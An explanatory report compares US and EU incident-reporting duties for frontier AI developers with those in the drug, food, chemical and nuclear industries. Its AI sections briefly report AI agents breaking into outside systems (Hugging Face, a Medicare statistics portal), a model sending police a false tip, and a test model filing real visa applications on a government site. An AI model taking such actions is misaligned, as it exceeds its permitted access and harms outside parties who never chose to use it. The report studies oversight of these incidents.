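# Why frontier AI developers have few reporting duties compared with the food, drug, chemical and nuclear industries

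## What a reporting duty is and what "minimal" means here

U.S. federal law requires companies that make food, drugs or chemicals or run nuclear plants to tell the government a great deal about the dangers of their work. They must file some of this information before selling a product or starting a reactor, and some within hours of an accident. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have far fewer such duties, and most of these come from individual states and the European Union (EU).

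A food company that discovers a dangerous ingredient in its product has 24 hours to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the FDA's *What is the Reportable Food Registry?* In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No federal statute clearly obliged OpenAI to report the break-in to anyone, a conclusion that *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reaches about AI "breakouts" in general. OpenAI then asked California for a stronger law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

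### The parts of a duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to an authority or the public. It has five parts: who must report, what fact or event makes the report due (the trigger), how soon the report must arrive (the deadline), who receives it, and what happens to a company that does not report (the penalty).

A flaw in one of the five parts can make a reporting duty ineffective. In some US states, data-breach laws were flawed only in their trigger, which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies then did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) takes this example from a study of breach-notification laws.

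Deadlines are also limited because the clock often starts only when the company discovers the event. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. A 24-hour deadline running from discovery could have saved some days after Anthropic detected the tip, but it would not have shortened the two months before that.

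Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, along seven dimensions. Their scheme covers the five parts, though without a separate entry for the deadline, and adds whether the reporter is anonymous, what the recipient does with a report, and the system's goal. The goal matters most, because a government may want reports in order to learn from failures or to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, since companies are less candid when they might be fined. Mandatory systems tend to focus on accountability and usually cover only severe harm.

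### Four kinds of report

Reports also differ in when they fall due and who reads them.

| Kind of report | When it is due | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market submission | Before a product may go on sale or a plant may run | A homeowner files plans with the city before building an extension |
| Event report | Within a fixed time after something goes wrong | A driver reports a crash in which someone got hurt |
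| Periodic report | At set intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong | A worker files a yearly tax return |
| Public disclosure | For as long as the product is on offer, to anyone who looks | A packet of biscuits carries a list of ingredients |

A regulator receives a pre-market submission while it can still refuse permission. It receives an event report only after the event, and if none arrives, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or somebody hid an event. A periodic report is due on a schedule, so the regulator at least notices when one is missing.

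Event reports can also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a duty to report only serious injuries or worse will miss most of the incidents that people could learn from.

### Neighbouring arrangements

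Without a reporting duty, a company can still inform a government voluntarily, but it chooses when to do so, whom to tell and what to include. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox.

Voluntary systems can still work very well. Since 1975, US aviation staff have sent more than two million reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power over airlines. When the railways copied this system, 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete hard, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. They also cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database of adverse events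 come from medical device makers that are legally required to file them. This suggests that a regulator relying on goodwill would receive fewer reports, though we don't know how many of those companies would have reported anyway.

Record-keeping is a separate obligation from reporting. A company may have to keep logs that it never sends to anyone, and without them it may have little to report. A September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, therefore makes a separate recommendation for rules on what data developers must preserve. Inspection requires government officials to go and look for themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aviation regulators, who may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

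Licensing goes further than any of these, because the company may not proceed until an authority agrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require approval before an advanced model's release. A licence normally involves a pre-market submission, since the agency needs information about the product to decide whether to approve it. But a company can owe the government a full report on a model without needing approval to release it.

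Incident reporting also differs from general information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust, whereas incident reporting starts with a specific event, goes from the company to an authority, and is usually required by law. The Forum is an industry body, and its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. So far, the companies have shared information under that agreement with each other, and sharing with governments is still only planned.

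The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels and warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members are the companies that would have to file, so they have an interest in narrow mandates. The worry is still reasonable, and it fits Wei and Heim's finding about fines and candour. GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory and test a safe harbour, a promise to spare companies some or all penalties for what they report.

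### Frontier models and how the law picks them out

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the program's output fits a very large set of examples. Kolt and colleagues use "frontier model" for a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. Laws need a definition that is easier to check, so the US state laws define a frontier model by the amount of arithmetic used to train it, which must exceed 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models, and some provisions apply only to developers above a certain revenue.

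An operation is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A processor that performs 10^15 of them a second would need 10^11 seconds, about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such processors running together at full speed would reach it in just under four months.

This test is practical because developers can estimate the count before training begins, when they have to secure and pay for the processors, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and a run of this size costs so much that the threshold spares universities and small firms. But the count is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may no longer cover the models legislators had in mind. President Biden's 2023 executive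 order used the same figure, 10^26 operations, as the initial threshold above which developers had to give the government information about training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A reporting law has to specify which stages of a model's development and use it covers. During training, the model acquires its abilities. In testing, also called evaluation, the developer or an outside laboratory gives the model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. In internal use, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or doing research. This may start long before release and continue after it. At release, the company makes the model available to customers or the public.

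With food, the danger to outsiders mostly begins when the product leaves the factory, but an AI agent with an internet connection can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two months of testing. A reporting duty that began at release would not have covered these filings, which is why GovAI wants reporting laws to cover training, evaluation and internal use.

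### Why governments require reports at all

The basic reason for a reporting duty is that the company knows more about the hazard than the government does, which economists call information asymmetry. An AI developer runs the tests, holds the logs and is often the first to see a failure, while officials depend on what it chooses to tell them. Kolt and colleagues describe an "information deficit" between industry and government, and note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose foundation models. They expect reports to help officials set priorities and to push less careful developers towards better practice.

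Reports also let an authority combine information that no single company has. The FDA uses its food reports to track patterns and decide where to send inspectors, according to its *Reportable Food Registry for Industry*. Some evidence suggests that mandates also change behaviour. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general was associated with an average drop of 10.1% in identity-theft complaints, possibly because companies became more careful.

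The argument has two limits. First, the asymmetry in AI is large but incomplete. GovAI notes that the public learned of some recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents had broken into. Second, a report helps only if the recipient can act on it. Kolt and colleagues argue that recipients should have technical competence, secure handling of sensitive material, legal authority and independence, a combination they say governments have yet to build.

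### The position in December 2026

The closest thing to a federal duty is a demand from the White House. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Measured against the five parts, the demand identifies who must report and sets a loose deadline, but its trigger is very broad. The channel for reports did not yet exist, because the task force had only just asked Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, to design one. No statute backs the demand with a penalty. Developers may well comply because they need the administration's goodwill, but that would not make the demand a legal duty.

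Within days, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) followed with joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It introduces the term "control incident" for a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. All ten of its practices are voluntary, including "Notify Government".

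Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, including one that covered incident reporting, but none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of which had become law.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), though the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until the start of 2027. Each law requires a report after a "critical safety incident". Fischer and Presta read the definition of that term as so narrow that no breakout so far has clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The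 EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", a broader category. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear whether the Act required this.

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers have no clear federal duty to report dangerous failures, limited duties under state law, and broader but disputed duties in the EU. "Minimal" describes what the law can compel, not how much companies publish, which is sometimes a lot. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI released a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. General laws may also cover some AI incidents, such as state breach-notification rules when personal data leak, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

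Five explanations might account for the gap. The first is that no federal agency has the legal authority to demand reports. The second is that reporting laws tend to follow disasters, and AI has not yet caused one large enough. The third is that reportable AI events are too hard to define. The fourth is that free-speech law, secrecy and fear of liability limit what a government can make companies disclose. The fifth is that politics has kept Congress from passing a law.

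## What food and drug companies must report

The FDA receives information about a new drug from before the first person takes it until its maker stops selling it. Food companies report much less, and for one large class of ingredients they do not have to tell the agency anything. Congress and the FDA built both sets of rules over decades, often after disasters.

### The duties of a drug company

The FDA calls the company behind a drug trial the "sponsor" and the doctors who give the drug to participants the "investigators." The table lists the company's main duties in the order they arise. Days are calendar days, except for field alerts.

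| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the FDA can do to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application to begin human trials | A plan to test an unapproved drug on people | 30 days before the trial starts | FDA | Block the trial |
| Trial safety report | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or other evidence of a significant risk | 15 days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies | FDA and all participating investigators | Suspend or end the trial |
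| Urgent trial safety report | An unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 days after the sponsor first receives the information | FDA | Suspend or end the trial |
| Annual trial report | The anniversary of the day the application took effect | 60 days after the anniversary | FDA | Suspend or end the trial |
| Marketing application | A plan to sell the drug | Before any sale | FDA | Refuse approval |
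| Alert report | A serious, unexpected adverse event in someone who took the approved drug | 15 days after the company first receives the information | FDA | Withdraw approval |
| Field alert | Contamination or a similar defect in a drug already shipped | 3 working days | FDA | Withdraw approval |
| Periodic report | All other adverse events | Every quarter for three years, then every year | FDA | Withdraw approval |

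Failing to make a required report is also a federal crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence. For most companies, losing a trial or an approval is probably the larger threat, since a drug without FDA approval earns nothing.

The federal rules for drug trials are in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. In its first application, the sponsor must describe how it makes the drug, submit the results of animal tests, set out the trial plan and report any earlier use in humans. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. The sponsor doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval, but the agency has the data and time to object before the trial starts.

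Once the trial is running, the sponsor must review safety information from every source, including foreign regulators, published papers and its own laboratory. Under the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a bad outcome in a participant needs a report if it passes three tests:

- It is serious. Death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects all count, and so do some lesser events that could lead to one of these without treatment.
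- It is unexpected, meaning that the sponsor's brochure for investigators does not list it at the severity or in the detail observed. If the brochure mentions hepatitis and a participant's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected because it is worse than the brochure's warning.
- Some evidence suggests that the drug caused it.

The third test excludes most of the events that sponsors don't have to report. People in drug trials are often ill, and some will die whatever they take. A single case is enough to meet the test if the event is rare and known to be strongly linked to drugs, as some liver injuries are. If the event is common among such patients anyway, the sponsor has to compare groups and report it only if it occurs more often among those taking the drug. If the trial is designed to measure deaths, the sponsor ordinarily reports them as the trial plan prescribes instead of one by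 one.

The sponsor must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that the drug causes cancer, even when nobody has been hurt. This applies even if another company ran the tests. It is the closest equivalent in drug law to a duty to report a worrying result from an AI evaluation.

### An unexpected death, day by day

Suppose a participant in a trial of an arthritis drug dies of liver failure. The investigator's brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, a much milder sign of liver injury. The investigator must tell the sponsor immediately, and the timeline is then as follows.

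- **Monday, March 2, 2026.** The sponsor learns of the death. The 7-day clock starts.
- **Thursday, March 5.** After reviewing the medical records, the sponsor determines that the drug may have caused the death. The 15-day clock starts.
- **Monday, March 9.** The FDA must know of the death by the end of this day.
- **Friday, March 20.** The FDA and every investigator who is receiving the drug from the sponsor must have the full safety report by this day. The sponsor has to identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse what the new case adds to them.

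The investigators must then pass the report to the ethics boards that oversee the trial at their hospitals. WCG, a company that offers such ethics review, updated its policy in spring 2026 and now asks for these reports within five calendar days, according to its *FDA IND safety reporting guidance*. In the example, the deadline would be March 25.

The sponsor must report "as soon as possible", so both deadlines are outer limits. If a sponsor used all its time, doctors at other hospitals could keep giving the drug for 18 days after the sponsor first heard of the death. The FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, a plain-language summary, counts the 15 days from first receipt, which would make the last date earlier, March 17. But the regulation, which is binding, counts from the sponsor's determination.

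The difference matters more when the cause is unclear. Suppose the sponsor first blames another medicine that the participant was taking, then changes its conclusion after an autopsy result on April 10. The safety report is then due by April 25, almost eight weeks after the sponsor learned of the death. The rule gives the sponsor a good deal of discretion, because the sponsor decides whether its drug caused the death, even though it has the most to lose from that finding. This discretion is limited, because the sponsor must investigate promptly and, if the FDA asks for more data, supply them within 15 days.

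### Approval and after

To sell the drug, the company must file a marketing application. It contains the full results of the animal and human studies, details of how the drug is made, the proposed label, and individual case records for participants who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event. The company must update the safety information while the FDA reviews the application. Unlike the application to begin trials, which takes effect unless the FDA objects, this one requires the FDA's approval.

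After a drug is approved, the company must report a wider range of events. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines an adverse experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The company must report every serious and unexpected one within 15 days of first receiving the information, even if it hasn't yet decided whether the drug was the cause. If such an event occurs in a study run after approval, the company must report it within 15 days only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause.

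The trigger is presumably wider for drugs on the market because each report is weaker evidence than a trial provides. In a trial, the sponsor can compare people who took the drug with people who did not. Once the drug is on sale, the company usually has a letter from one doctor about one patient, which rarely proves that the drug caused the problem. The FDA can pool thousands of these cases, so the regulation calls for details that make them comparable: the patient's age and weight, the dose, the lot number, whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient started again.

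The company includes less urgent events in its periodic reports, along with an analysis of the period's alerts and what it has done about them, such as changing the label. A distributor whose name is on the label has the same 15-day duty, or it can pass each report to the drug's maker within five days. The company must keep its records for ten years. A separate section of the eCFR, *Other postmarketing reports*, also requires it to file field alerts about defects in drugs it has already shipped. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, either in trials or after approval.

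The FDA receives more than two million reports of adverse events and medication errors a year, according to HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025). The National Library of Medicine counts 7,150,527 events in the agency's drug database from October 2021 to December 2025, or about 1.7 million a year. These figures include both compulsory reports from companies and voluntary ones from doctors and patients. *FAERS adverse event report data 2026*, an overview by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, gives roughly six million a year for all seven of the FDA's older databases, which also covered products such as vaccines and medical devices.

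None of the core duties changed in 2025 or 2026. The FDA last amended the trial safety rule in 2010 and the post-approval rule in 2014. However, it did change how it handles the reports. It began publishing drug reports daily in August 2025, and in March 2026 it launched a single system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace its separate databases.

### Food: registration and the 24-hour report

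Most foods need no approval, so the FDA starts with much less information. A company that makes, processes, packs or stores food for sale in the United States must register each facility with the agency. The U.S. Congress' *FDA Food Safety Modernization Act* (2011) added a duty to renew every two years and let the FDA suspend a facility's registration if its food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. A suspended facility may not sell food. A registration lists who is making what and where, but includes no evidence that the food is safe.

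Food companies file event reports through the Reportable Food Registry, an online portal that Congress ordered in 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *Reportable food registry*, whoever registered the facility must report when there is a "reasonable probability" that eating or touching the food will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. The company must report within 24 hours of determining this. The registry does not cover infant formula. Failure to report is a crime with the same maximum sentence as in the drug rules.

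A spice company, for example, might learn from a laboratory that the pepper it shipped last week contains salmonella. It must file a report within 24 hours of recognising the danger, and must also investigate the cause if the contamination may have started in its own plant. The FDA can then order it to notify its peppercorn supplier and the sausage makers that bought the pepper, and can order each of those to notify the next company in the supply chain. A number issued with the first report links all the later ones, so the agency can trace the pepper through companies that may not know of each other.

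The company would not have had to report anything if the pepper had been contaminated at its own plant and the company had found the salmonella before shipping, then destroyed or treated the pepper. If the salmonella had come in with the supplier's peppercorns, the company would have had to report it even after catching it before shipping, presumably because the supplier may have sold the same peppercorns to others. The law excludes near misses that begin and end inside one company, which gives companies a reason to test before they ship.

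After receiving a report, the FDA must issue an alert if it considers one necessary to protect public health. For most foods, it can also publish a one-page notice. Grocery chains with 15 or more shops must display the notice within 24 hours if they sold the product, and keep it up for two weeks. Reports to the registry can also be the basis for a recall under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*. The agency first gives the company a chance to recall the food itself, and can order a recall if the company refuses. Congress last amended the registry in 2011. The FDA doesn't appear to publish a running total of registry reports, as it does for drugs, so it is hard to say how often companies use the registry.

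### Ingredients that the FDA never hears about

Since 1958 a company has needed the FDA's approval before it uses a new food additive. Congress made an exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exception makes sense for vinegar or salt, but the law does not require the FDA to decide which substances qualify. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have for nearly 70 years been able to decide "on their own" that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the agency.

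Ingredients "generally recognized as safe" must meet a standard as high as the one for food additives. The evidence of safety must be public and show a reasonable certainty of no harm, but nobody outside the company has to check it. In the economic analysis for its current reform proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA concedes that it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after a public health concern emerges.

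Companies can voluntarily notify the FDA about a substance, and from 1998 to March 2025 the agency accepted 1,309 such notices for evaluation. By then it had finished with 1,215. It had no questions about 961, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and found the evidence insufficient in 23. The analysis also estimates that about 2,000 substances are in use based on a company's own conclusion, without any notice. This estimate is uncertain because the FDA took a 2011 estimate of 1,000 as its minimum, assumed a maximum of 3,000 and used the midpoint. If it is roughly right, companies notified the FDA about roughly 40% of the substances for which notice was optional. A further 1,740 flavourings rest on the judgement of a panel convened by the flavour industry's trade association.

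The FDA proposed in August 2026 to make the notices compulsory. DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows how limited the new duty would be:

- A company could start selling an ingredient before it files a notice, and could go on selling it while the FDA evaluates the notice.
- The company would meet its duty once the FDA accepts the notice as complete, whatever the agency later concludes about safety.
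- Failing to file would not make the ingredient unlawful. The FDA would only take the failure into account when deciding which ingredients to review.
- Seven exceptions would apply. One lets companies file a shorter submission for ingredients already on sale, provided they do so within a year of the rule taking effect.

The penalty is the weakest of the five parts of the proposed reporting duty. The deadline is only slightly stronger, since a company may file after sales begin. Consumer Reports objects in *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) that the FDA would still not require a safety evaluation before sale. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step forward but said that the FDA would still lack complete information about chemicals already in food. It urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make manufacturers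 disclose their safety data on such chemicals.

FDA officials defended the limits at a webinar in October, saying that the exemption from approval would stay (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Congress wrote that exemption into the statute, so the agency could hardly remove it by regulation. It may also lack the power to require notices. According to Food Safety Magazine, the FDA agreed in 2016 that it had no express statutory authority to do so. The proposal reverses the agency's long-standing position, and companies could challenge it in court.

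Reform will be slow. Comments on the proposal were due on December 9, 2026, but the FDA has extended the deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time, according to Beach's *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* (2026). According to Petfood Industry's *FDA GRAS rule timeline pushed to December 2026*, published before the proposal, a final rule was unlikely before late 2028 or 2029. Companies would then have about 20 months to comply, so they would have until the middle of 2030 at the earliest. The FDA published its proposal four months sooner than that forecast assumed, so the final rule could also come somewhat earlier. JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* describes bills that members of Congress have introduced to reform the exception.

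### What the rules depend on

The FDA regulates all of these products, so the ingredient exception helps show why some companies report and others don't. A company that needs FDA approval, as a drug maker does, must give the agency its safety data first, and the agency can withdraw approval if the company doesn't report. For the exempt ingredients, Congress required neither approval nor a separate report, so the FDA has had to rely on companies to report voluntarily and seems to have been told about fewer than half of the ingredients. Congress can also require reports where no approval is needed. A pepper maker can sell a batch without approval, but a statute requires it to report salmonella within 24 hours.

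The rules also depend on investigators being able to identify the product. A drug report includes a name, a dose and a lot number, and a food report includes a product code and a use-by date. Investigators can analyse ten thousand reports about one drug together because they all concern the same substance. An AI developer may update a model many times, and the model's behaviour can vary with the instructions and tools a customer gives it, so each report would need to record much more to be comparable with others.

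Finally, most of the triggers concern harm to people who took the drug or ate the food. The main exceptions are the animal and laboratory findings that sponsors must report during trials. People who are harmed, or their doctors, can complain to the FDA, which gives it a source of information besides the company, even though many drug reactions go unreported. When an Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, any harm fell on an outside organisation that had never chosen to use the product, so a rule triggered by injury to a customer would not have produced a report.

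## What chemical companies and nuclear plants must report

A chemical or nuclear accident can injure people who never bought anything from the company, so regulators can't rely on customers and their doctors to tell them about it. Most reports from these industries concern events at the plant. A chemical company mainly has to report after a chemical has escaped or someone has been hurt. A nuclear plant must also report when a safeguard fails, and even when a safeguard is triggered and works, because something else must have gone wrong first.

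### Five duties for chemical companies

Chemical companies send most of their reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their main reporting duties come from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Clean Air Act, and the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986 after the Bhopal gas leak in India.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
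|---|---|---|---|
| New-chemical notice | A plan to make or import a substance that is not on the EPA's inventory | At least 90 days before production or import | EPA |
| Notice of substantial risk | Information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | "Immediately", which the EPA generally reads as 30 days | EPA |
| Release notice | The escape of more than a set quantity of a listed chemical | Immediately, with a written follow-up | State and local emergency officials |
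| Accident report | An accidental release that causes death, serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage | 8 hours | Chemical Safety Board |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Making, processing or using more than a set quantity of a listed chemical | July 1 every year | EPA, the state and the public |

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a new-chemical notice, in which a company describes the substance, how much it plans to make, how people will use it and how workers might be exposed to it. The company must attach any test results it already has, but it doesn't have to run tests for the notice. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. Because companies must hand over only the results they have, a company that expects bad results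 has a reason not to test.

Until 2016, a company could start production 90 days after filing a notice if the EPA did nothing. Congress then changed the law so that the EPA must decide on each new chemical before production starts. This makes the notice more like an application to sell a drug than one to begin human trials.

Section 8(e) of the same act covers what companies learn about a chemical later. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes the chemical must report serious findings, even if nobody has been hurt. An animal study that links a solvent to birth defects can be enough to require a report. Drug sponsors have a similar duty to report worrying laboratory findings, and both duties have the same weakness, because the company decides whether its own finding is serious enough.

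In 1981 DuPont learned that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It did not tell the EPA, which received the information 20 years later from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont settled the EPA's claims over this and related failures for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability.

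Regulators can also neglect the reports they receive. The Intercept reported in 2021 that companies had sent the EPA at least 1,240 notices of substantial risk since January 2019, and that the agency had put only one of them in its public database.

Release notices leave much less to the company's judgement. A plant must report when it releases a set weight of a chemical within 24 hours, such as 10 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of ammonia. It must call state and local emergency officials and, under the federal Superfund law, the National Response Center, a hotline that the Coast Guard runs. The plant doesn't have to notify state and local officials if the release exposed only people on its own site. The food registry has a similar exclusion for contamination that a company causes, finds and fixes before shipping.

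The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. In 1990 Congress told it to require accident reports, but it did so only in 2020, after environmental groups sued and a federal judge gave it a year to act. By early 2025 the board had received more than 450 reports under the 2020 rule, or roughly 100 a year. The White House proposed in 2025 to close the board, which would leave no one to receive these reports.

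The Toxics Release Inventory is both a periodic report and a public disclosure. Plants in certain industries with at least ten full-time employees must state how much of each listed chemical they released, recycled or treated during the year. For most of the chemicals, a plant must report if it made or processed at least 25,000 pounds, or used at least 10,000 pounds in other ways. Roughly 21,000 plants file each year. The EPA puts the figures online, where neighbours and investors can compare plants, and some research suggests that this has led companies to cut their emissions.

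Fines can reach about $50,000 a day for each violation of the Toxic Substances Control Act and about $70,000 under the Right-to-Know Act. Someone who knowingly fails to report a release can also go to prison for up to two years. For a large company, the fines become serious only if the violation lasts a long time, as DuPont's did.

### Gaps in the chemical rules

The largest gap dates from 1976, when Congress required notices for new chemicals but exempted those already on the market. The EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 of them. The agency could order companies to test an old chemical, but generally only if it already had evidence of a possible risk. In the law's first four decades, the EPA required tests on only a few hundred old chemicals and restricted about five. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and told it to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority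 chemicals under way, but at that pace it will take a very long time to evaluate most of the old chemicals.

The exemption resembles the one for food ingredients that companies judge to be safe, but it is narrower in one respect. A company that learns of a substantial risk from an old chemical must still report it to the EPA, even though the agency has no safety review of the chemical.

Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapse on July 28, 2023. The programme had required sites that held more than set amounts of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals to report their stocks to the Department of Homeland Security. The department identified about 3,200 high-risk sites, which had to submit security plans and admit inspectors. Many sites presumably kept their guards and fences after the lapse, but the department could no longer inspect them or learn when a new site acquired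 dangerous chemicals.

Most chemical reporting also leaves out near misses. Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, about 12,000 plants must file a plan at least every five years that includes a worst-case scenario and a history of serious accidents. Plants with more hazardous processes must also investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, but they keep the findings on file and only have to send them to the EPA if it asks. The agency tightened the programme in 2024, then announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the changes.

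### Nuclear plants report near misses

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor. The licence includes Technical Specifications, which set limits on how the plant may operate, such as how many emergency pumps must be working and how long the plant may run with one out of service. The NRC approves these limits in advance, so it and the company share a written description of normal operation, and a departure from it can trigger a report. The federal guidance on AI training from October 2026 similarly defines a control incident by the limits an operator set, but an AI developer chooses those limits itself.

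The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets out the phone calls a plant must make. If operators declare an emergency, they must call the NRC right after they notify state and local authorities, and within an hour of the declaration. In all but the lowest class of emergency, they must also activate a data link to the NRC within that hour. If they depart from the Technical Specifications to protect the public, which the rules allow in an emergency, they must report that within an hour too.

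Many other events need a call within four or eight hours, or a written report within 60 days under the eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*. Several of them involve no harm to anyone:

- The plant begins a shutdown that its Technical Specifications require (four hours).
- The reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor, activates while the reactor is running (four hours).
- Emergency cooling water enters the reactor's coolant system in response to a genuine signal, or should have entered it and did not (four hours).
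- Staff discover a fault that could have prevented the plant's equipment from removing heat or containing radioactive material, even if nobody needed that equipment at the time (eight hours).
- The control room loses a significant portion of its indicators (eight hours).
- One cause disables two backups that were supposed to be independent (60 days).

The last trigger matters because nuclear safety depends on backups. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose a shared cause, such as the wrong lubricant, disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. The pair will fail about eleven times as often as the plant's engineers assumed. People would learn this from injuries only after both pumps failed when needed, but they can learn it earlier from a report on the shared cause.

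The rules exclude some minor events. A plant doesn't have to report a safety system that starts as part of a planned test, or the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have done the job. It also doesn't have to report a safety test that was done late, as long as the equipment passed.

Most of the phone deadlines run from the event. A nuclear plant therefore has less room for delay than the sponsor of a drug trial, since instruments show when a reactor shuts down. A hidden fault is harder to date, and the plant can't report it by phone until someone finds it. The rules cover faults and other events that staff discover up to three years after they occur.

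### An unplanned shutdown, hour by hour

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. on Monday, June 1, 2026, a pump that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators fails. The water in the steam generators starts to run low, so the reactor protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, and auxiliary pumps start automatically to help remove it. The safety systems work as designed, nobody gets hurt and no radioactive material escapes.

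| Deadline | What the plant owes the NRC | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 a.m. on Monday | A phone call | The protection system shut down a running reactor |
| 10:00 a.m. on Monday | A second call, unless the first covered the pumps | The auxiliary pumps started in response to a genuine signal |
| Throughout the event | Immediate updates | Conditions get worse, or staff learn more about what happened |
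| Friday, July 31 | A written event report | The protection system and the auxiliary pumps both activated |

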